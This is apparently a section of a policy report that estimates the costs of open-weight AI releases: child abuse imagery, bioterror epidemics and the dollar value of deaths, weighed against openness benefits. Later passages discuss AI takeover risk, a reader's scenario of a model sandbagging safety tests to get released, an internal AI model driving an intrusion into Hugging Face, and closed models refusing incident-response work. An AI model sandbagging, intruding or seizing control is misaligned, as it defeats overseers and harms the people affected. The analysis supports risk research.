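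Court awards are another source of numbers, and some concern images. US federal law requires a person convicted of possessing or distributing child abuse images to pay at least $3,000 to each victim who seeks restitution. Victims can also sue for a fixed $150,000 instead of proving their losses, whether the crime involved images or physical abuse. But the $3,000 applies to each defendant, so a victim whose images led to 100 convictions could be owed $300,000, while one whose abuser the police never caught would get nothing. Legislators also choose such amounts partly to punish and deter.

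Surveys of willingness to pay could capture what wages and court awards miss, including what people would pay to protect strangers' children. If 10 million households would each pay $5 for a program that prevents 100 cases, together they value preventing each case at $500,000. But many people would give the same $5 to prevent 1,000 cases, which would cut the value per case to $50,000. Others would refuse to name a price.

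### A worked illustration

An analyst could combine these figures as follows:

**Yearly damage = identified victims × cost per victim × share attributable to open models**

NCMEC's count of 275 victims over two years averages 137.5 a year. Most known victims are girls, so the calculation uses Letourneau and colleagues' figure for girls plus the loss of quality of life, a total of $323,735 per victim. Multiplying the two gives about $44.5 million a year before applying the share.

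| Assumed share attributable to open models | Damage, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 22.3 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

The share in the first column is the only factor with no data. The 64% from 4chan can't replace it because that figure covers a different kind of material and measures which models people used. An attributable share has to exclude images that offenders would otherwise have made with a closed service. If that were true of half of the 64%, the share would be 32% and the damage about $14 million. The share for one new release would usually be even smaller, since offenders could keep using older open models.

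The other two factors are also poorly supported. NCMEC counts only victims whom investigators identified. The Children's Commissioner for England estimated that about one in eight cases of child sexual abuse comes to the authorities' attention. If the same were true here, the damage with a 100% share would be about $356 million. The cost per victim could be too high, because it is based on abuse cases rather than images. Using the figure of £45,000 per victim from the British work on online abuse gives about £6 million.

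The illustration also leaves out every adult victim. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who described immediate distress, isolation and damaged relationships. Cui and colleagues counted thousands of files showing people who were not celebrities, but did not count how many different people the files showed, so even the first factor, the number of victims, is missing for adults.

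### Images of invented children

Some AI-generated images depict children who do not exist. The formula gives these images a cost of zero, because they have no identifiable victim. IWF's 8,029 files may include many of them, but IWF does not publish a separate count. (It does list 82 cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic items separately, under a different UK law.)

AI-generated sexual abuse images can harm real children. Some of the models that produce them learned from photographs of real abuse, and survivors may suffer from knowing that offenders are using their images this way. Investigators can also lose time checking whether a realistic fake shows a child who needs rescuing.

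The largest possible cost is additional physical abuse. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the imagery could reinforce sexual interest in children and lower inhibitions. IWF cites a survey of 5,171 users of child abuse imagery in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. The survey did not focus on AI images. It also cannot establish that viewing caused the behavior, because people already inclined to abuse children may be more likely to seek out the imagery.

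The IWF says there is no evidence that synthetic images reduce harm by replacing real ones, as some have suggested. An analyst would need to estimate how synthetic images change the number of children abused and multiply that change by a cost per victim, such as $323,735. Ten additional victims a year would add $3.2 million. Nobody has measured the change, so any figure for images of invented children should stay on its own line, so readers can see that it depends on a guess about behavior.

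### Whether to put a price on it at all

Many people would object that pricing this harm is itself wrong, because once the damage is valued at $44.5 million a year, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Nagle and Yue's estimate of what users would have lost without open models in 2025 starts at $350 million, nearly eight times as much. Comparing only these two figures would favor open models, which implies that cheaper AI for some people could make up for the sexual abuse of others who never agreed to the exchange.

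The usual argument for putting a cost on abuse imagery is that leaving the harm out counts it as zero. An analysis that adds up benefits and fraud losses but omits abuse imagery reaches the same total as one that assumes the imagery does no damage. The same problem affects Letourneau and colleagues' estimate for boys, which makes abuse of a boy look about a quarter as costly as abuse of a girl because they had no usable figure for men's lost earnings.

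The reply is right that omitting a cost can mislead readers, but a poor estimate can mislead them in a similar way. They may take $44.5 million as the full cost, although it excludes all adults and any child investigators did not identify. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by listing the number of victims next to the dollar total and stating that the total does not include them.

Even a much better estimate would probably look small in dollars. The $356 million figure is about 0.5% of the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate for AI-enabled cybercrime. The method mainly counts lost wages and medical bills for a limited number of identified people, whereas most people condemn the abuse of even one child, whatever it costs the economy. In the poll IWF published, 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The question was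 not about costs, and a low total would give few of them reason to change their minds.

Governments can act on that view by requiring developers to meet a condition before anyone weighs the benefits of a release. The United Kingdom has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse imagery, whatever other value they might have. A condition for general-purpose models would still involve a trade-off. If a safeguard costs $2 million and prevents ten children from becoming victims, requiring it implies that protecting each child is worth at least $200,000.

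## Estimating damage from mass-casualty misuse

The deadliest misuse in most discussions of open-weight models is an attacker starting an epidemic with a virus made in a laboratory. No terrorist has done this, so researchers have no past losses to base an estimate on, whereas for cybercrime they do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Luca Righetti, 2025) estimates each condition for such an attack and multiplies the results. Righetti, who also worked on the $500 billion cybercrime estimate, concludes that AI with certain abilities and no safeguards could cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. This increase is relative to a world where AI lacks those abilities, not one where the same model stays closed.

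### The six factors

Righetti considers only lone attackers, meaning one to five people who are not following orders from a state or a terrorist organization. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The formula is:

**Expected deaths a year = people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic**

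The first four factors differ by education. Righetti's central estimates for a world without the new AI abilities are:

| Factor | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
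| People who would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The number of people with the relevant degrees and wealth is the easiest factor to estimate, because governments publish data on both. Experts disagree much more about what share of them could make a virus. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated that 55% to 75% of highly skilled people could, while a larger survey implied about 11% for biologists with PhDs.

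The expected number of successes also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti assumes that about half of them give up with each doubling of the time required, so only 8% of those who work at it for a month continue for a year. On the survey's figures, this 8% accounts for 63% of the successes expected among science graduates. AI would therefore not change the total much unless it helped people who now quit after three to six months.

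Someone who can make a virus in a well-equipped laboratory may still get caught or fail for practical reasons. For comparison, Righetti cites a database of past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 21 of 82 individuals (26%) succeeded. Some of his summary tables label this 26%, and a separate figure of 65%, as the shares who would be stopped, but his detailed calculation uses both as success rates. The tables also use 26% for non-experts, while his text settles on 50%, which would raise the final risk with AI from about 1% a year to about 2%.

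After these three factors, Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could make a virus and avoid being stopped.

**Share who would try.** Very few people want to kill indiscriminately on this scale, and the evidence on how many is some of the weakest in the estimate. Righetti counts about two cases in 30 years in which science graduates might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one. That implies 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents are about ten times as common, at 32 in 400 million person-years.

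Public records may miss many foiled or abandoned plots. They include about 0.3 US incidents a year involving the poison ricin, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend such attacks is above ten. Experts in the larger survey gave much higher rates for would-be epidemic attackers, up to 100 per million PhD biologists. Righetti gave those answers little weight because he thought some respondents had misunderstood the question.

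Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%. He multiplies the chances that a suitable virus is already known (40%), that the attacker chooses it (50%) and that it spreads (80%), then rounds the result up from 16%. He withholds much of the evidence for security reasons, so outsiders can do little to check the estimate.

The estimate of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic is based on natural pandemics and has a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding pandemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so a few extreme pandemics account for much of it.

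Together, the factors give a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths a year. (Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, but Righetti reports the median of many simulations rather than their average.)

### What the new AI abilities would change

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. It would cross one if a trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory within three months. It would cross the other if graduates with AI could write attack plans that a panel of security experts rated as satisfactory.

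| Result | Before AI crosses the thresholds | After |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti considers it 90% likely that the true value lies in the range in parentheses. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are non-experts, who are less likely to try.

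The second threshold does not directly affect the result. The share of non-experts who avoid being stopped stays at 26%, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower natural ability of the newly capable people.

He also doubles the share of non-experts who would try, because more people may attempt something that has become easier. Without that assumption, the final risk would be about 40% lower. The assumption is plausible, but a laboratory trial cannot test it.

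If AI also helped people discover new epidemic viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year. That is still about half the 100,000 a year that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated for open-weight models. Righetti's estimate leaves out attacks by states and larger terrorist groups, as well as weapons that don't spread from person to person, so it is probably too low for biological misuse as a whole.

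### How far other forecasters agree

Righetti paid six experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to review the model and supply their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000), an increase half as large as Righetti's. Among the six experts alone, the estimate of expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000.

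This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which could have pulled their answers toward his. Some of them also gave non-overlapping ranges for the same factor, so they disagreed much more than the similar medians suggest.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a larger group of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's numbers. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether through an attack or a laboratory accident. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

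An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, the increase would imply 30,000 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants expected AI to reach that test result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers mean that the higher risk already applies. But the same experts' median risk estimate was lower, at only 1.25%, for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, which would be far more dangerous than a high test score. People find it hard to distinguish between such small probabilities, so these answers are better evidence that experts expect some increase in risk than of its size.

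### How much closed weights would help

For a decision about releasing a model, the most relevant part of the survey is about safeguards. In the world where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median expert thought that several measures together would reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the measures were:

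- a requirement that the most advanced models have closed weights, with protections against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules
- a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders

The reduction of 0.85 percentage points therefore isn't an estimate of the effect of closed weights. Governments can require DNA companies to screen orders whether models are open or closed, and screening hinders attackers who use either kind. Closed weights are harder to separate from protections against jailbreaking, because users can remove those protections from an open model.

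The benefit of closed weights also depends on whether DNA companies screen orders. Suppose screening alone would reduce the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.6%, and closed weights with protections would reduce it to 0.8% without screening. If no country required screening, closed weights would lower the risk by 0.45 percentage points. If major economies already required it, closed weights would lower the risk by 0.2 points, from 0.6% to 0.4%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, closed weights would prevent an expected 450 deaths a year in the first case and 200 in the second. The 0.6% and 0.8% are invented, and an analyst would need real estimates of both to use the survey in a tally.

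Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths has a similar limitation, because he assumes that AI companies take no precautions. If a closed service's safeguards prevented three-quarters of those deaths, publishing the weights instead would add 9,000 deaths. If the safeguards prevented only a quarter because attackers often got around them, publication would add 3,000. It would add close to none if an equally capable open model were already available.

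### How much AI has helped people so far

These forecasts assume that AI substantially helps non-experts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) reviewed the early evidence and found little support for this assumption. In one experiment, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, but there was no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 both included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

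Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". Several of them worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which publish model weights, but their criticism of the experiments is sound. An attacker also needs more than good information, and none of these studies tested whether people could do the laboratory work.

However, small studies can easily miss a real effect, and the models have improved since. The OpenAI study used GPT-4, which came out two years before o3 matched the virologists. But although o3's score shows that a model can answer difficult questions, it doesn't show that a beginner can use the answers.

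*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five laboratory tasks that modeled the process of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

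Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

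Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even so, the results count against the idea that those models had crossed Righetti's laboratory threshold, which is a gain of 10 percentage points. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the effect of AI between a decrease of about 10 points and an increase of about 7.

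Righetti's model produces a lower damage estimate for mid-2025 when it uses the trial's result. If AI multiplies non-experts' success rate by 1.4 and changes nothing else, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to about 2,200 a year. At the top of the trial's range, they rise to about 2,800. The increase is small because biologists with PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of the attacks Righetti expects without AI. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants were beginners at both biology and using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

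The newest evidence suggests that later models would help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reexamined the participants' conversations with AI. They report that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, whereas 2026 models were more accurate. This weakens one reassuring explanation of the trial, that beginners failed only because they lacked skills no chatbot can teach. But the study compared advice rather than people's success in a laboratory, so it doesn't provide a new number to replace 1.4.

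Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested beginners on a computer instead. Its participants were ten people without science backgrounds and 47 with scientific and programming experience. Studies like this are easier to repeat whenever a new model appears, but they leave out the physical work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

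The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of its forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the laboratory trial's results. They thought the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. In Righetti's model, multiplying non-experts' success rates by five, with everything else unchanged, also roughly doubles the risk.

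That agreement is encouraging, but the sources are not fully independent. Righetti built the model, helped write the larger survey and was a senior author of the laboratory trial.

### Converting the deaths into dollars

Righetti's $100 billion figure is 12,000 deaths multiplied by a value of a statistical life of $8.75 million, which gives $105 billion before rounding. He bases the $8.75 million on guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Most victims of a pandemic would live outside the United States, though, and Righetti notes that lower values are defensible for worldwide deaths. An appendix to his report marks a method that gives $3 million as "preferred". The table compares several values.

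| Basis for the value | Value per death, $ million | Value of 12,000 deaths, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for incomes around the world | 1.3 | 16 |
| $100,000 for each year of life lost | 3 | 36 |
| Righetti's choice | 8.75 | 105 |
| US Department of Transportation, 2026 | 14.2 | 170 |

In the first row, a death in a rich country counts as a greater loss than one in a poor country, which many people would reject. The last two rows use an American figure for everyone. None of these values measures how bad a pandemic would be, and the choice among them changes the total more than tenfold for the same number of deaths.

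The damage estimate also depends on the choice of forecast. At $8.75 million per death, the damage is about $53 billion for the 6,000 additional deaths implied by the reviewers' medians, $17.5 billion for the experts' 2,000, and less than $2 billion for the 200 implied by the laboratory trial's central estimate.

All these totals are averages, so they count 2.5 million deaths in one disaster the same as 2.5 million spread over centuries.

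### What a pandemic costs besides deaths

The $100 billion leaves out lost economic output. Righetti estimates that a pandemic killing 2.5 million people would cost $1.43 trillion, about 1.3% of one year's world output. That works out at $570,000 per death:

**12,000 deaths × $570,000 ≈ $6.8 billion a year**

Adding this loss to the $105 billion raises the total by less than 7%, to about $112 billion. At $3 million per death, the same loss raises the total by 19%, from $36 billion to about $43 billion, so deaths account for most of the total in both cases.

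The economic loss per death falls as pandemics get larger. Righetti cites 2006 estimates in which a pandemic with 1.4 million deaths costs 0.8% of world output in its first year, while one with 142 million deaths costs 10.5%. The second kills about 100 times as many people but costs only 13 times as much. A fixed $570,000 per death would therefore understate the cost of small outbreaks and overstate the cost of very large ones.

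Much of the economic damage from a pandemic comes from efforts to avoid infection. A World Bank estimate for a pandemic like that of 1918 puts the loss at 3% of world output, with two-thirds of it due to these efforts. If people stay home and governments stop a virus early, the economic loss could be large even though few people die. Righetti's model does not count an outbreak that kills 5,000 people as an epidemic, so it leaves out the cost of stopping one.

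Dollar totals can also obscure who bears the losses. Suppose people in poorer countries lose 10% of their income and people in richer countries lose nothing. World output then falls by only 0.8%, although the average person loses 5.2% of their income. Righetti describes how an analyst could give more weight to losses in poor countries but leaves this adjustment out of his main estimate.

The value of a statistical life already reflects what people expect to earn and spend, so if lost output also includes the lost wages of those who die, those wages are counted twice. The costs of closed businesses, illness among survivors and missed schooling are separate. Righetti's $570,000 includes part of these costs through lost output, but he does not price illness or missed education separately.

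## Adding the two sides

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to weigh the harms of open models against their benefits. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is about eight times Righetti's, concludes that the harm from publishing models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would exceed the economic benefits of openness. Greenblatt still considers publication probably worthwhile because it might slightly lower the chance that AI systems take control from humans, but does not quantify that benefit.

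### Checking the 100,000 deaths

Greenblatt wrote the post after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The 100,000 deaths are the yearly difference between a world where developers publish the weights of models that can do this and a world where nobody does and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

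This comparison fits a release decision better than Righetti's comparison of more and less capable AI. It also favors closed models, because Greenblatt was unsure that the safeguards in use at the time were good enough. The estimate covers all such open models together, so it would overstate the effect of one more release.

Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. The post estimates that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1%, the result is well short of 100,000:

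**30 million deaths × 0.1% = 30,000 expected deaths a year**

Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, which is near the limit of what "somewhat more than 0.1%" could mean. A smaller increase could be enough if the pandemics were larger, but with an increase of 0.15 points they would have to kill 67 million people on average. Greenblatt says that a few extreme events account for much of the risk and that one widely reported attack could inspire others. The estimate of 100,000 is therefore possible, but it includes a judgment about extreme cases that is not part of the two published inputs.

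### What openness would have to be worth

Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the yearly harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of world output. To offset this harm, openness would have to raise GDP by the same amount compared with releasing the same models closed, and Greenblatt doubts that it would. The calculation compares both harm and benefit with the same alternative, which few discussions of open models do.

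The available evidence supports the doubt. Nagle and Yue's estimate of what users would have lost without open models in 2025 was at most $1.23 billion, about one-eightieth of the lowest harm figure. To close the gap, the uses and price effects it omits and the growth of open models since then would together have to be worth around 80 times that estimate.

GDP misses much of what people gain from free goods, so a better test is whether openness is worth $100 billion to its users. The result also depends on which estimate of the benefits an analyst uses. Özcan and colleagues cite a figure of 2.2% of GDP for open-source software. Worldwide, that would be about $2.4 trillion a year, more than twice Greenblatt's highest estimate of the harm, but the 2.2% figure is unreliable even for ordinary software.

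### How AI takeover changes the result

If only the economic figures counted, Greenblatt would consider these releases harmful. The verdict changes because Greenblatt estimates a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would take control of the world from humans and might kill most or all of them. Greenblatt expects perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes, an average weighted by the probability of each outcome.

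Open weights could reduce this danger in two ways. Researchers outside the AI companies could retrain a model however they liked, examine its internal computations, and study versions that never refuse a request. More people would also see what AI can do and take its risks seriously, which Greenblatt thinks could make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power.

The post does not estimate how far these effects would cut the risk, saying that this depends on "tricky quantitative questions". It is possible to work out how large the cut would have to be. With a world population of 8.23 billion, a 20% expected death rate means about 1.65 billion expected deaths, so release would have to remove only a tiny part of the risk to save 100,000 lives:

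**100,000 ÷ 1.65 billion ≈ 0.006% of the risk**

If all the expected deaths came from takeover, lowering its chance from 30% to about 29.998% would offset one year's 100,000 deaths from open models. But those deaths recur every year, while a takeover happens once. If open models remained this dangerous for ten years, release would cause a million deaths and would have to lower the chance of takeover to about 29.98% to offset them.

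Such a small cut in the chance of takeover may seem easy to achieve. If all safety research outside the AI companies lowers that chance by one percentage point, dangerous open models would have to account for only 0.2% of the reduction to offset one year of deaths, or 2% to offset ten years.

However, nobody could measure a change of 0.002 percentage points, or even tell whether it was a decrease or an increase. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could help outside researchers make AI more capable, which would probably be bad. They could also cut the leading companies' profits and slow them down, which might be good. One reader of the post described a worse possibility, in which a dangerous model deliberately does badly on its developer's safety tests, the developer publishes it, and copies spread beyond anyone's control. If release raised the chance of takeover by 0.002 percentage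 points, expected deaths would double to 200,000 in the first year.

Expected deaths are a better unit than dollars for the takeover risk. At $10 million each, 1.65 billion deaths come to $16,500 trillion, about 150 years of world output. The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, so it has no clear meaning at that scale. Expected deaths do leave out the loss of human influence over the future, which Greenblatt also counts as a harm of takeover. For anyone who gives that loss weight, an even smaller cut in takeover risk would justify release.

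The argument is much weaker for people who think takeover is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 0.3% would need release to remove 0.6% of the risk instead of 0.006%. Greenblatt agrees that accepting the deaths probably wouldn't make sense if governments and companies were going to handle future AI risks well.

### What Greenblatt would do

Greenblatt thinks release would probably be beneficial but would not campaign for it, because the deaths would be "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Greenblatt also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against release, partly because open models are popular and a fight over them would be politically damaging. Greenblatt would consider it aggressive for a company to publish such a model unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

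The favorable verdict applies only to models within a certain range of ability. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Models that significantly speed up research on new biological weapons would probably also be too dangerous to release. Open models have become much more capable since 2025, so anyone applying the verdict to a new model should first check that it falls within this range.

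Companies could also make a model safer before publishing it. Greenblatt guesses that removing dangerous virology from the training data could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a determined attacker could later train the model on that material. On the post's figures, this would prevent 50,000 to 67,000 deaths a year. Better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability.

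Companies could also give safety researchers better access to closed models, which Greenblatt says would make open weights much less valuable. If such access provided 90% of the research benefit, the remaining 10% would have to offset all the deaths from open weights, so the total benefit would have to be ten times as large.

### What readers objected to

The most direct objection to the benefit was that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models, V3 and R1. According to one reader, they mostly worked with much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of R1. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest closed with little loss to research. Small models will also take longer to become dangerous, and removing biology from their training data costs less because customers rarely choose them for that subject.

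According to the reply, researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and would move to larger ones, but there was a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter for safety research. That possibility seriously weakens the case for release, since safety research is one of only two main sources of the benefit. Researchers could check this by counting how many published safety papers use each model and assessing whether a smaller model would have worked as well.

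Another reader argued that few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply. People sent in many, but terrorists have rarely tried anything like them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of such attackers greatly reduces the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts were enough to justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Publicity could also increase the number of attempts, much as mass shootings in the United States seem to inspire others.

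A third reader thought 0.1% was too low. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave higher probabilities, but for any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, which could be far smaller than COVID-19. If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, the 0.85-point reduction that the experts expected from closed weights and other safeguards combined would prevent about 21,000 deaths a year. For it to prevent 100,000 deaths a year, the average epidemic would have to kill nearly 12 million people. So the reader could be right about the probability, and Greenblatt's total could still be too high.

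Vasco Grilo compared Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths with the toll of past epidemics. He calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That rate implies 2.36 million deaths in 2025, so Greenblatt's estimate would be an increase of about 4.2%. Grilo did not know whether this was too high or too low, and we can't tell from the comparison, because the frequency of natural epidemics is little evidence of how many people would start one deliberately. For scale, if better vaccines and monitoring cut deaths from all epidemics by a little over 4%, they would save about as many people as Greenblatt expects to die because of open models.

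### Other attempts to weigh both sides

Other writers have compared harms and benefits without putting them in dollars or deaths. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of four policies for an AI model that a company has already trained:

- keep access under the company's control
- give selected defenders an early copy, then publish the weights
- publish immediately with default safeguards
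- publish immediately with few restrictions

For each policy, Commey calculates a score in arbitrary units:

**Score = (benefits − harms, summed over time) − one-time cost of being unable to recall the model**

Commey discounts later years and counts the one-time cost mainly against open releases. The central idea is that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A volunteer who maintains open-source software might have no alternative, while a state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model.

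In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking one, compared with 50% for a defender. Immediate release therefore brings new access to defenders more often than to these attackers. But it also helps petty criminals, few of whom would have found a substitute, and this can outweigh the gain for defenders.

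With Commey's central inputs, giving defenders access 1.72 years before publication scored best, at −1.07. Immediate release with safeguards scored −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and release with few restrictions −1.96. Only the differences between scores matter, because the formula counts some harm even when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the AI model does more harm than good.

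Each policy scored best for some combinations of inputs, and Commey did not estimate those inputs from data. The paper lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure, including how long attackers take to find a substitute and how many criminals could act only with an easy public release. The first quantity does not apply to Greenblatt's comparison case, which assumes that attackers have no equally capable open model to turn to.

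Commey also describes a benefit that the dollar estimates miss. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The security team tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with the help of GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own computers. OpenAI later found that one of its internal research models was the main driver of the intrusion. Closed providers could set up emergency access for incident responders, so only part of the benefit in such cases depends on open weights.

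*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the net effect of openness an empirical question. The answer depends on whether attackers gain more from access than defenders gain from having many people examine and test a model. The paper leans toward openness because most users act in good faith, but a count of users doesn't measure how much harm each can do. If one user in a million caused $1 billion in damage, the average would be $1,000 per user, which could easily exceed what a typical user gains.

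In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expects criminals with open models to cause billions of dollars in hacking damage, after which governments would panic and ban such models. On this view, the harm would not continue year after year, and people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning. He is also reassured by a list of past biological attacks by non-state groups, in which the median death toll is zero.

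That median is poor evidence about expected deaths. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median would be zero but the average would be 30,000. A ban also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Alexander accepts that AI might go from doubling the effectiveness of biological attacks to multiplying it by 1,000 before anyone attempted one, leaving governments no warning. Still, the argument points to a gap in the yearly estimates, none of which includes a government response after the first disaster.

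### The published figures side by side

The table lists the main dollar figures side by side. A gross figure leaves out costs or gains that would offset it. Sexual abuse imagery has no row because the available estimates give a cost per victim, not a yearly total for images made with open models.

| Estimate | Year published | $ billion a year | Scope | Comparison case | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
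| Nagle and Yue: missed savings | 2025 | 24.8 | Paid access to AI models worldwide | Users keep paying for closed models when better, cheaper open ones exist | Gross of switching costs |
| Nagle and Yue: extra spending without open models | 2025 | 0.35 to 1.23 | Paid access to AI models worldwide | Users buy the cheapest adequate closed model | Net of what users now pay for open models, but incomplete |
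| Lukosiute and colleagues: all cybercrime | 2026 | 500 | Worldwide, with or without AI | No cybercrime | Gross |
| Anterola and colleagues: AI-enabled cybercrime | 2026 | 135.8 | One open model as capable as Mythos Preview | No AI | Gross of defenders' gains |
| Righetti: epidemics | 2025 | About 100 (12,000 deaths) | Lone attackers, no precautions by AI companies | Less capable AI | Gross of any benefits |
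| Greenblatt: epidemics | 2025 | 100 to 1,000 (100,000 deaths) | All open models that substantially help amateurs | Closed models with good safeguards | Gross of any benefits |

### Why the figures do not add up to a total

Someone in a hurry might take one figure for savings, one for cybercrime and one for epidemics, and subtract:

**$24.8 billion − $135.8 billion − $100 billion = −$211 billion a year**

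The three numbers are based on different comparisons. In the first, the same open models exist in both cases. The second compares an open model with no AI, and the third compares two levels of AI ability. None of them compares publishing a model's weights with offering the same model closed.

The rows also describe different AI models, from the open models of mid-2025 to one as capable as Mythos Preview. Subtracting the harms of a powerful model from the benefits of weaker ones makes release look worse than it is, because a more powerful model would probably be more useful too.

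Adding every row on the harm side would count some damage twice. Righetti and Greenblatt both estimate deaths from engineered epidemics, and Anterola and colleagues derived their figure from Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime.

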